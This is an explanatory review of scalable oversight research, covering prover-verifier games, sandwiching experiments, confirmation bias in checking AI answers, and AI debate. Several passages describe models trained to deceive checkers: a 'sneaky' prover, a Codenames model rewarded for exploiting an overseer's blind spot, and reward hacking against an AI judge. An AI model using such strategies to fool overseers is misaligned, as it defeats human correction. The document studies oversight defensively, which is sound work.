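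Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models at OpenAI to write checkable solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round had the following steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was right, using examples marked against reference answers.
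2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned a reward for right solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the prover earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
4. The new solutions became training examples for the next verifier, which had to learn to recognise the latest deceptions.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training progressed, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones, so the game also produced a model that was better at misleading them. A developer would deploy only the helpful role.

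People made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as when checking those from a less heavily trained model. The game avoided most of this increase in errors, but the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One is trained only to solve the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution in a form a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In principle, this keeps the first model's accuracy. The rewritten explanation may no longer describe how that model reached its answer, but this matters little if the new argument is valid.

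It is unclear how far these results extend to expert work. The raters could have solved the grade-school problems themselves with more time, and every problem had a reference answer to train on. Skipped steps may cause similar errors in a small verifier and a hurried person, which would explain why the training helped people. The verifier's errors are less likely to resemble those of an oncologist who doesn't notice that a literature review has left out a trial.

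### Authors who judged attempts at their own questions

Experts can sometimes judge difficult AI work without any of these methods. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the studies rejected both results.

The authors had already done the research, so they had done much of the checking before they saw the agents' results. They had probably also learned which comparisons were informative and which could mislead. Because the studies were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the authors' conclusions and repeat them.

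A developer can arrange this for other fields by paying specialists to evaluate attempts at questions they have just finished studying. But each test question requires a whole study, and the specialist may reject sound work that takes a different route. Specialists can also miss errors on familiar subjects, as when scientists overlooked fabricated citation details in answers about their own papers. Two rejections also don't show how often authors would accept a convincing but wrong result.

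### Judgments that remain

Suppose an 84-year-old patient who keeps falling asks whether to stay on a blood thinner. Stopping raises the risk of a stroke, and continuing raises the risk of a serious bleed. Trials can estimate both risks for similar patients. Written criteria can require the AI to mention both risks and ask which outcome the patient fears more. But two good cardiologists may still recommend different things, and what happens to this patient won't show which of them was right.

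The importance of a result is just as hard to test. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the machine-checked proof of Fermat's theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People had proved the theorem decades earlier, and a mathematician can think the formal version is correct and impressive but uninformative. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's papers address 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models chose the problems on that list.

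## How sandwiching experiments work and what the first one showed

When no proof checker or measured outcome can settle whether an answer is right, a person has to judge it, perhaps with help from an AI critic. It is hard to test whether the critic helps. Suppose raters use one to review 100 long proofs that no mathematician has had time to check, and they approve 70. Nobody knows which of the proofs are right, so the raters' decisions can't be scored.

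Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks that somebody else can judge. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than its supervisors but less than a group of experts, so the model is sandwiched between them. The supervisors do as well as they can without the experts' help, and researchers then use the experts' answers to judge how well the supervisors did.

### Cotra's proposal

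Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it in more detail and reported the first experiment based on it.

Cotra's example of sandwiching is getting medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its training data included more medical research than any clinician could read, but also outdated studies and social media posts about health. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only the answers the model kept giving. Clinicians would then judge the advice.

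A full experiment has these steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model has the knowledge to do, but on which it does much worse than experts when someone simply asks it.
2. People who can't do the task reliably themselves supervise the model. They can question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote earlier.
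3. The supervisors stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. Experts review the model's work and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. Researchers revise the supervision method and repeat the earlier steps, until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and how badly it fails when it fails.

The ban on expert help is strict because even a few expert answers would let the supervisors adjust their method until it reproduced those answers. A developer whose model knew more than every expert would have no such answers. The supervisors also have to decide for themselves when to stop, as that developer would.

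Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that succeed on the first attempt across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Developers would then have some reason to trust those methods on tasks where no expert can check the result, though a method could still work on every task that experts can score and fail on harder ones.

The design also requires the model to have useful knowledge that it doesn't reliably provide. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small intervention, such as showing it some good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable but performs badly when someone simply asks. Better supervision can fix misalignment, but it can't draw out knowledge the model doesn't have.

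Researchers still use the sandwiching design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model in writing software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result. The aim is for the non-expert to get results close to those of expert supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although OpenAI's automated code reviewer does a related job for software.

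### How a capable person can become the weaker supervisor

The supervisors in a sandwiching experiment can be trained, capable people if researchers give them too little time or withhold part of the material. For example, the model might get a whole report while its supervisors see only a few paragraphs. The expert can then be a similar person with the full text and plenty of time.

This makes the design useful for studying specialists who run out of time. Suppose several cardiologists, like the one described earlier, each have fifteen minutes to compare two answers about blood thinners. Other cardiologists could spend two days on the same pair and agree on a reference label. Researchers could then give some of the hurried cardiologists an AI critic and measure whether it brought their labels closer to the reference.

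However, a method that helps raters who lack time may do little for raters who lack knowledge, and vice versa. If an AI points a hurried cardiologist to the right paragraph of a trial report, she can understand it, but someone without medical training might read the same paragraph and not realise that it settles the question.

The careful answers can also be wrong, in which case the experiment would mark a hurried rater down for being right.

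### The first experiment

Anthropic published the study by Bowman and colleagues in November 2022. It used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, and people were at a disadvantage for a different reason in each.

The questions in MMLU come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many require specialist knowledge. Participants couldn't search the web, so they had only their own knowledge and the model's responses. The questions in QuALITY, a dataset that Wen and colleagues later used, are about texts of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any fluent reader with a university education should be able to answer them after reading the text, but participants had only five minutes.

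The data company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, and then a different 100 alone. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained with RLHF to be helpful. The instructions for QuALITY included a warning that anyone who just asked the assistant for the answers would get less than three quarters right.

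Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in the situations sandwiching is meant to imitate. Participants could therefore learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, and never had to judge a method's reliability without feedback. The feedback seems to have had little effect on scores, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

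Bowman and colleagues left one participant out of the results for each task. Without the assistant, one person scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. The researchers suspect that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading, though they can't rule out cheating. Excluding them made sense because someone who does better than the model can't act as the weaker supervisor, but it also removed the two people the assistant was least likely to help.

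| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

More confident people's votes counted for more. In the best prompting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and answered from the reasoning that a preference model scored highest. In the last row, the MMLU figure is a guess at what a panel of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

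On both tasks, one person working with the model was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model at its best, and much more accurate than people alone. This is human-AI complementarity, which was absent from most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Participants answered 100 questions with the model and 100 others without it, while the model's own scores cover the full question sets. An easier or harder sample could have changed any of the human scores by several points.

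### Questioning the assistant

Participants developed several ways of getting better answers. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They often asked for definitions before mentioning the question. In one case, a participant had to identify the kind of legal restriction created by a deed that limited land to large plots with single-family homes. The participant asked the assistant what each of the four options meant before asking which one fitted, and got the right answer.

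For QuALITY, participants asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text to see if the quotation was real. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often used a distinctive word they could search for. A hurried expert could check an AI's claims about a long report in the same way.

Participants could still be confidently wrong. With the assistant's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but 81% of those answers were right and about 16 were wrong.

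Bowman and colleagues give an example of a participant accepting false claims that sounded plausible. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant used a tactic that others had found helpful, asking about options separately as true-or-false questions and resetting the conversation between them. The participant chose democratic leadership after the assistant rejected authoritarian leadership both times and, in one reply, named democratic leadership as the most productive. But one reply gave laissez-faire leadership as the least productive style, and the other gave authoritarian leadership. Resetting the conversation had exposed this contradiction, a sign that the assistant was unreliable, but the participant either missed it or didn't think it mattered.

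### What the transcripts suggest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that skilful questioning of the assistant had helped people do well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, more questioning was associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each extra message was associated with a drop of about 7% in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the assistant at all.

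*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, reports that Bowman's team also repeated the experiment with a stronger model. In the repeat, the difference on MMLU was larger, at 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, the original experiment showed almost no difference (4.53 messages for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones), and the repeat showed no reliable difference.

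Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people on MMLU answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, people would have sent few or no messages on questions they already knew, and would usually have gotten them right. This approach would have been little use on QuALITY, where people hadn't had time to read the text.

### How answering or deferring beats both sides

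Someone can follow this rule without checking anything the model writes. Suppose a person takes a test of 100 four-option questions. She knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck. The model gets 60% right both on the questions she knows and on the ones she guesses.

| | 40 questions she knows | 60 questions she doesn't know | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
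| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Person who answers or defers | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Better model alone | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Person who answers or defers to the better model | 40 | 45 | 85 |

With the original model, the rule gives 76 right answers, well above what she or the model achieves alone. To follow it, she only has to know which questions she can answer. But she accepts all 24 of the model's wrong answers on the other questions.

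The gain over the model alone is

$$k(1 - w)$$

where $k$ is the share of questions the person knows and $w$ is the model's accuracy on those questions. In the example, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.16, which accounts for the 16 extra right answers. Once the model knows everything the person knows, $w$ is 1 and the gain is zero. The better model in the table scores 85 with or without her, and she accepts all 15 of its mistakes.

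A developer who saw only the pair's accuracy rise from 76 to 85 could easily conclude that supervision was improving, even though the person had stopped contributing anything. Recchia and colleagues warn that the advantage in the original experiment may fade in this way as models gain more complete factual knowledge.

Specialists know more of the answers in their field, so the rule should keep working for them after it stops working for other people. It still wouldn't help with the answers they most need to check, the ones that go beyond what they already know.

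### How well the explanation fits

The rule of deferring to the model on unknown answers closely predicts the MMLU result. If people guess at random when they don't know an answer, participants' accuracy of 57.2% without the model means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Deferring to the model on the rest, at its accuracy of 57.2%, would give a total of 75.6%, compared with the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

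Some of this agreement could be luck. If the model also did worse on questions that people didn't know, the rule would give a lower score. If people got better answers out of the model than it gave when asked directly, the rule would give a higher one, up to about 80% if they matched the best prompting method.

For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, and participants scored 76.8%. Even 72% overstates what the rule could achieve, because anyone who spent the five minutes looking for the answer in the text had no time left to ask the assistant. Participants may have done better because they checked quotations. But if they got answers from the model as accurate as those from the best prompting method, the rule would predict about 77%, so their score doesn't prove that they caught the model's mistakes.

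The voting results also fit the idea that people deferred to the model more on MMLU than on QuALITY. On MMLU, combining four people's answers by vote raised accuracy over one person's by 8.8 percentage points when people worked alone, but by only 2.6 when they had the model, as one would expect if they had all copied some of the same mistakes from it. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it, so people's remaining errors there seem to have been more independent. These differences come from samples of 100 questions, so a few questions going the other way would change them noticeably.

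The message counts have another possible explanation. Hard questions take longer, and people get more of them wrong even when they check everything the assistant tells them. Someone who carefully questioned the assistant on the hardest questions would produce the same pattern as someone who deferred to it.

Participants also sent about five messages on average, when simply deferring to the assistant would have taken only one or two. Some of those messages came from having to give the assistant the question themselves and from resetting the conversation about twice per MMLU question. Even so, many participants did more than ask once and accept the reply. The transcripts don't show whether the extra questioning improved their answers, and Recchia and colleagues write only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

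A direct test would check whether people accepted the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones on questions they couldn't answer alone. The original data don't allow this test because each person answered different questions with and without the model, so nobody knows which of the assisted questions they could have answered alone. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran new experiments on subjects that most participants knew little about, and had them give their own view before they saw the AI's.

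## Whether oversight methods do better than trusting the model

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, people who accept all its answers will be right equally often. An oversight method that takes hours of work should do better than that, or at least catch some of the model's mistakes. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were more accurate than their model, perhaps because they already knew some of the answers. When Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, the advantage disappeared.

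### Open consultancy as the baseline

In open consultancy, a model chooses the answer it believes and argues for it, and a person decides whether to accept it. An expert rater who reads a single AI answer is in much the same position as that person. Many experiments instead compare oversight methods with a baseline in which researchers assign the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On two-choice questions, a person who always trusts this model is right only 50% of the time, so an oversight method can beat the baseline and still do worse than trusting a model that is usually right.

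Suppose that a model is right on a share $w$ of two-choice questions. A judge rejects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is

$$w(1-f) + (1-w)c$$

This exceeds $w$, the score for accepting everything, only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{w}{1-w}$$

When the model is right 75% of the time, the judge has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than trusting the model. The ratio has to be more than 19 when the model is right 95% of the time. A judge whose skill stays the same will therefore eventually do harm as models improve.

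Judges with the same accuracy can differ in how useful their labels are for training. If 75% of a model's answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer is 75% accurate, but the labels are useless because they are all the same. A judge who rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones is also 75% accurate, but 86% of the answers they accept are right. Experiments should therefore report separately how accurate judges were when the model was wrong.

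Researchers still have reasons to assign the adviser's side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the assigned adviser as a worst case of RLHF, where a model argues equally well for true and false answers because raters can't tell them apart. Assigning sides also gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who tested both assigned and open consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say the assigned adviser is probably a weak baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

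### Sixteen hours of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and estimated the probabilities again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong.

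GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions to research for each answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, participants in both groups did slightly worse on average than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but the published averages and spreads make it unlikely that the guidance raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with guidance did worse. The second wave of 39 showed no such difference, and the researchers hadn't planned to compare the waves, so this is weak evidence that guidance does harm.

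The guidance was mediocre. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% of the items would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the items that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% would help. Each set of six included at least one useful item, but participants had no way to know which. Participants who received guidance became less confident in GPT-4's right answers than the other group, but were no more suspicious of its wrong ones.

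### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But after 20 minutes of trying to check a wrong answer, they were still, on average, more confident in it than when they started.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' written explanations give this some support. One participant wrongly decided that a piece of hearsay was admissible because it seemed to fit several exceptions, adding, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another concluded that the AI's answer must be right after finding nothing that specifically disputed it.

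A third participant barely understood the legal question and went with the AI because it was usually right. This is closer to automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

Finding nothing wrong with an answer is only weak evidence that it is right if the search was unlikely to reveal an error. Suppose that GPT-4 gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and that people researching them discover five of the errors. Of the other 95 answers, 75 are right, so a careful person's confidence in each should rise from 75% to 79%. Confidence in the five answers found to be wrong should fall to about zero. Average confidence in all 25 wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 63%. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing.

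That conclusion depends on only 12 wrong answers, which were the same for everyone. A few may have had misleading sources online that would also have fooled an unbiased reader. Nobody did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer first from the difficulty of the subject.

### Arguments for both answers

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues let 192 people recruited through Prolific question the model directly. Each participant got four questions on the same subjects and spent about seven minutes on each. The model, an older GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it themselves.

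Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, the half who had only the conversation reached 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. The other half, who first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers, reached 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's score. Reading the arguments had no reliable overall benefit.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to it. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but to beat the model they needed to be more than three times as likely.

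Questioning the model sometimes worked. In 40 of the 72 conversations, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer.

People who had read arguments for both answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. These readers also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. Reading both sides may have made them more sceptical of the model without making them much better at judging when to doubt it. Jain and colleagues tested a similar display, with AI arguments for opposite verdicts, and it didn't clearly improve overall accuracy either.

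### How debate works

Someone who reads two separate arguments still has to find the flaws in each. "AI safety via debate", a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes having two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's arguments. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, rewarding the winner encourages each copy to expose the other's mistakes.

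If one debater defends a literature review that omits the only large trial with a negative result, the other can win by naming the trial. The judge can then look it up, even without having known it existed.

Debate works only if it is harder to convince the judge of a lie than to refute it. If both debaters cite trials that the judge doesn't have time to read, the more convincing debater may win even when wrong. Researchers have mostly tested debate with people who lack the information to answer the question themselves.

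### Debates with human judges

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text choose the right one. The team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

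Michael and colleagues used more skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges could see only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose and the software confirmed as genuine. The judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models and also hid the story from the judges.

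Two newer experiments examined people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The researchers balanced their groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general view.

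| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser | Adviser's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | Assigned, wrong half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | Assigned, wrong half the time |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70.1% | 60.0% | Assigned, wrong half the time |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.8% | Assigned, wrong half the time |

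Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving judges no arguments, so there was no adviser to take a side. The description of the COVID-19 experiment's adviser comes from Carro and colleagues, who used the same baseline. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser, and found no difference between the two methods in that test.

Debate led by about ten points in all four experiments, but this doesn't show that debate beats trusting a model. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, while people judging debates about it scored 88%. The two sets of questions differed somewhat, but the scores suggest that a person would have done at least as well by giving a model the story and accepting its answer.

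The gap is much wider in the results from Carro and colleagues, who also tested five commercial AI models as judges. Before reading any debate, these models picked the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time. Human judges were right 57.6% of the time after debate, and 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones. Even a model weaker than the debaters would have been more accurate than the human judges.

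Supporters of debate can fairly reply that it is meant for models people have reason not to trust. A model's accuracy on known scientific facts is weak evidence of whether it would be honest when it could gain by lying. Assigning one debater the false answer tests whether the truth has an advantage in an argument, and it does seem to have one, at least when both debaters can see the source and the judge can't.

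The size of that advantage is uncertain in the newest experiment. People who judged debates started at 41.3%, worse than guessing, while those with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so some of the debate group's improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages also imply fewer than 100 people in each group, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point gap in their final scores.

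### Rhetoric in a debate

In a debate between AIs, the presence of an opponent may not protect the judge from persuasive language. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the trick.

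The experiment probably makes debate look more vulnerable than it is. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only the rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict and moved no judge's verdict in the other direction.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. The experiment can't show whether debate was better or worse than open consultancy, because both sides were assigned their answers and no judges heard from a single adviser.

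### When the model chooses its own side

Most experiments that let the adviser choose which answer to defend have used AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, a weak AI judge was equally likely to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the adviser had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate when the adviser had chosen the wrong one.

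Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further by letting the critic agree or disagree with the answer. They compared this with open consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic clearly helped in three pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers while rejecting about as many right ones. In the other two, it made no reliable difference.

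Two conditions separated these groups. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is promising but needs further testing, because it rests on only five pairings. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer might get most of it from one independent critique, without a long debate.

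Elasky and colleagues averaged the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. A judge who accepts every answer scores zero for wrong answers, so the average can't exceed 0.5, however good the model is. This metric makes sense for training labels, but it doesn't establish whether the judge's decisions were more accurate overall than accepting every answer.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what this means for training. In its baseline, a model solved mathematics problems and received a reward when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. This resembles open consultancy as originally defined, which also trains the adviser to be as convincing as possible. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

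| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with reference answers | 77.3% |

The first two rows differ little, but the baseline's accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because a developer without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

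The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But the limit also stops the critic from explaining complicated errors properly, which could be a serious problem when the answer is a forty-page proof.

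### What specialist judges might change

None of these debate experiments used specialists to judge arguments in their own field. Recchia and colleagues note that confirmation bias may be weaker when the judge finds the answer easier to evaluate, as an expert might.

If the conditions Elasky and colleagues identified also apply to people, specialists would be better at checking a critic's claims but would benefit less from the critic. For example, a critic that knows less cardiology than a cardiologist can do little for her except help her work faster.

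*FindTheFlaws*, the collection of correct and flawed solutions described earlier, provides some evidence on specialists working without debate. Recchia and colleagues asked a clinician to judge AI-written solutions to difficult medical exam questions. The clinician's F1 score was 0.55, and the best AI model's was 0.94. Because 160 of the 222 solutions were flawed, someone who accepted them all would have scored about 0.44. In the flawed solutions, the clinician identified the actual error 34% of the time and the model 80%.

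A critic as good as that model could greatly help such a clinician. But the questions were chosen to be hard, and the reference verdicts came from several clinicians, so some of the single clinician's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. When clinicians checked surgery answers sentence by sentence, a majority vote of three scored 0.940, almost the same as the best model's 0.936.

### Keeping a trusted answer in reserve

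*FindTheFlaws* lets researchers test an oversight method without showing the judge or the AI critic where the errors are. Afterwards, they can use the experts' notes to check whether the judge rejected a solution for the right reason, and whether a debater won by exposing a real mistake or by inventing one.

Judging an argument's reasoning is much harder than judging its verdict. When an argument reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reason, the best model identified the fault in it 40% of the time and a human programmer 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues used another AI model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty to these scores.

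Researchers can also choose the overseer's weakness themselves. In an experiment based on the word game Codenames, a model learned to give a clue that would lead a partner to as many target words as possible without leading to any forbidden word. The overseer was a program that estimated how well each clue would work but ignored some of the forbidden words. A second program without this flaw provided the reference score. To find out how badly the flaw could mislead, the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting it:

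$$R = R_o + \alpha(R_o - R_r)$$

$R_o$ is the flawed overseer's score, $R_r$ is the reference score, and $\alpha$ sets how much the model gains from the difference. With $\alpha$ at 0.375, the partner found about 0.65 fewer target words per game, but the flawed overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, so someone who saw only that score would have missed nearly all of the damage.

When a critic had to name a forbidden word that the clue might suggest, the overseer no longer had to look for those words itself, so ignoring them no longer had an effect. The critic couldn't have helped an overseer that misjudged how closely two words were related. Similarly, an AI critic can show a cardiologist a trial she overlooked, but she may still misread it.

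### When the experts who score the experiment are wrong

These tests are only as reliable as the withheld answers used to score them. In the Codenames experiment, a program calculated those answers, and the mathematics experiment used final answers that a computer could compare. For a treatment plan or a literature review, the answers would have to come from experts, who can also be persuaded that a wrong answer is right.

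Suppose a sandwiching experiment compares two oversight methods on 100 two-choice questions, and the experts' reference answers are wrong on 10 of them.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the experts are right (90 questions) | 88 | 88 |
| Right where the experts are wrong (10 questions) | 8 | 0 |
| Total right answers | 96 | 88 |
| Score against the experts' answers | 90 | 98 |

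Researchers could choose Method B even though Method A is better if Method B makes a model's false claims convincing to both the hurried raters and the experts. Unrelated mistakes in the reference answers would lower both methods' scores and do much less to change their ranking.

Cotra's original procedure carries this risk because experts review the model's work at the end. A model that has learned to convince the supervisors could convince the experts with the same arguments. Having the experts write their own answers before seeing the model's would remove its direct influence. But they would still share some beliefs with the supervisors, and they might not be able to answer the most difficult questions reliably.

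Planted errors avoid much of the problem, but Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may differ from the ones a deceptive model would make. Questions whose answers a computer can check provide a more reliable reference, but developers have less need for human oversight there.

Researchers can also test an oversight method by rewarding the model for fooling the overseer, as the Codenames researchers did. Success against a model that is trying to defeat the method is stronger evidence than success with a cooperative model. But rewarding the deception requires a trusted score, so researchers can't run this test on tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

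Judges can also be biased before an experiment starts. Recchia and colleagues point out that people may guess what a model would answer even when nobody tells them. Someone judging whether a highly capable model is safe may expect it to be, and read both sides of a debate with that expectation. The researchers suggest giving judges the model's normal answer before testing an oversight method, to see whether the method still works on people who already lean towards that answer.

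### Carrying the results over to harder tasks

Debate's advantage doesn't necessarily shrink as questions get harder. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives an AI judge's results separately for easy and hard questions about stories. In the table's middle row, the judge saw arguments for both answers, but neither side responded to the other.

| What the judge saw | Easy questions | Hard questions |
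|---|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate still beat the single adviser by nine points. On easy questions, nearly all of that gain came from the judge seeing both sides, while on hard ones the exchange between the debaters may also have helped. Even with debate, the judge got about a third of the hard questions wrong.

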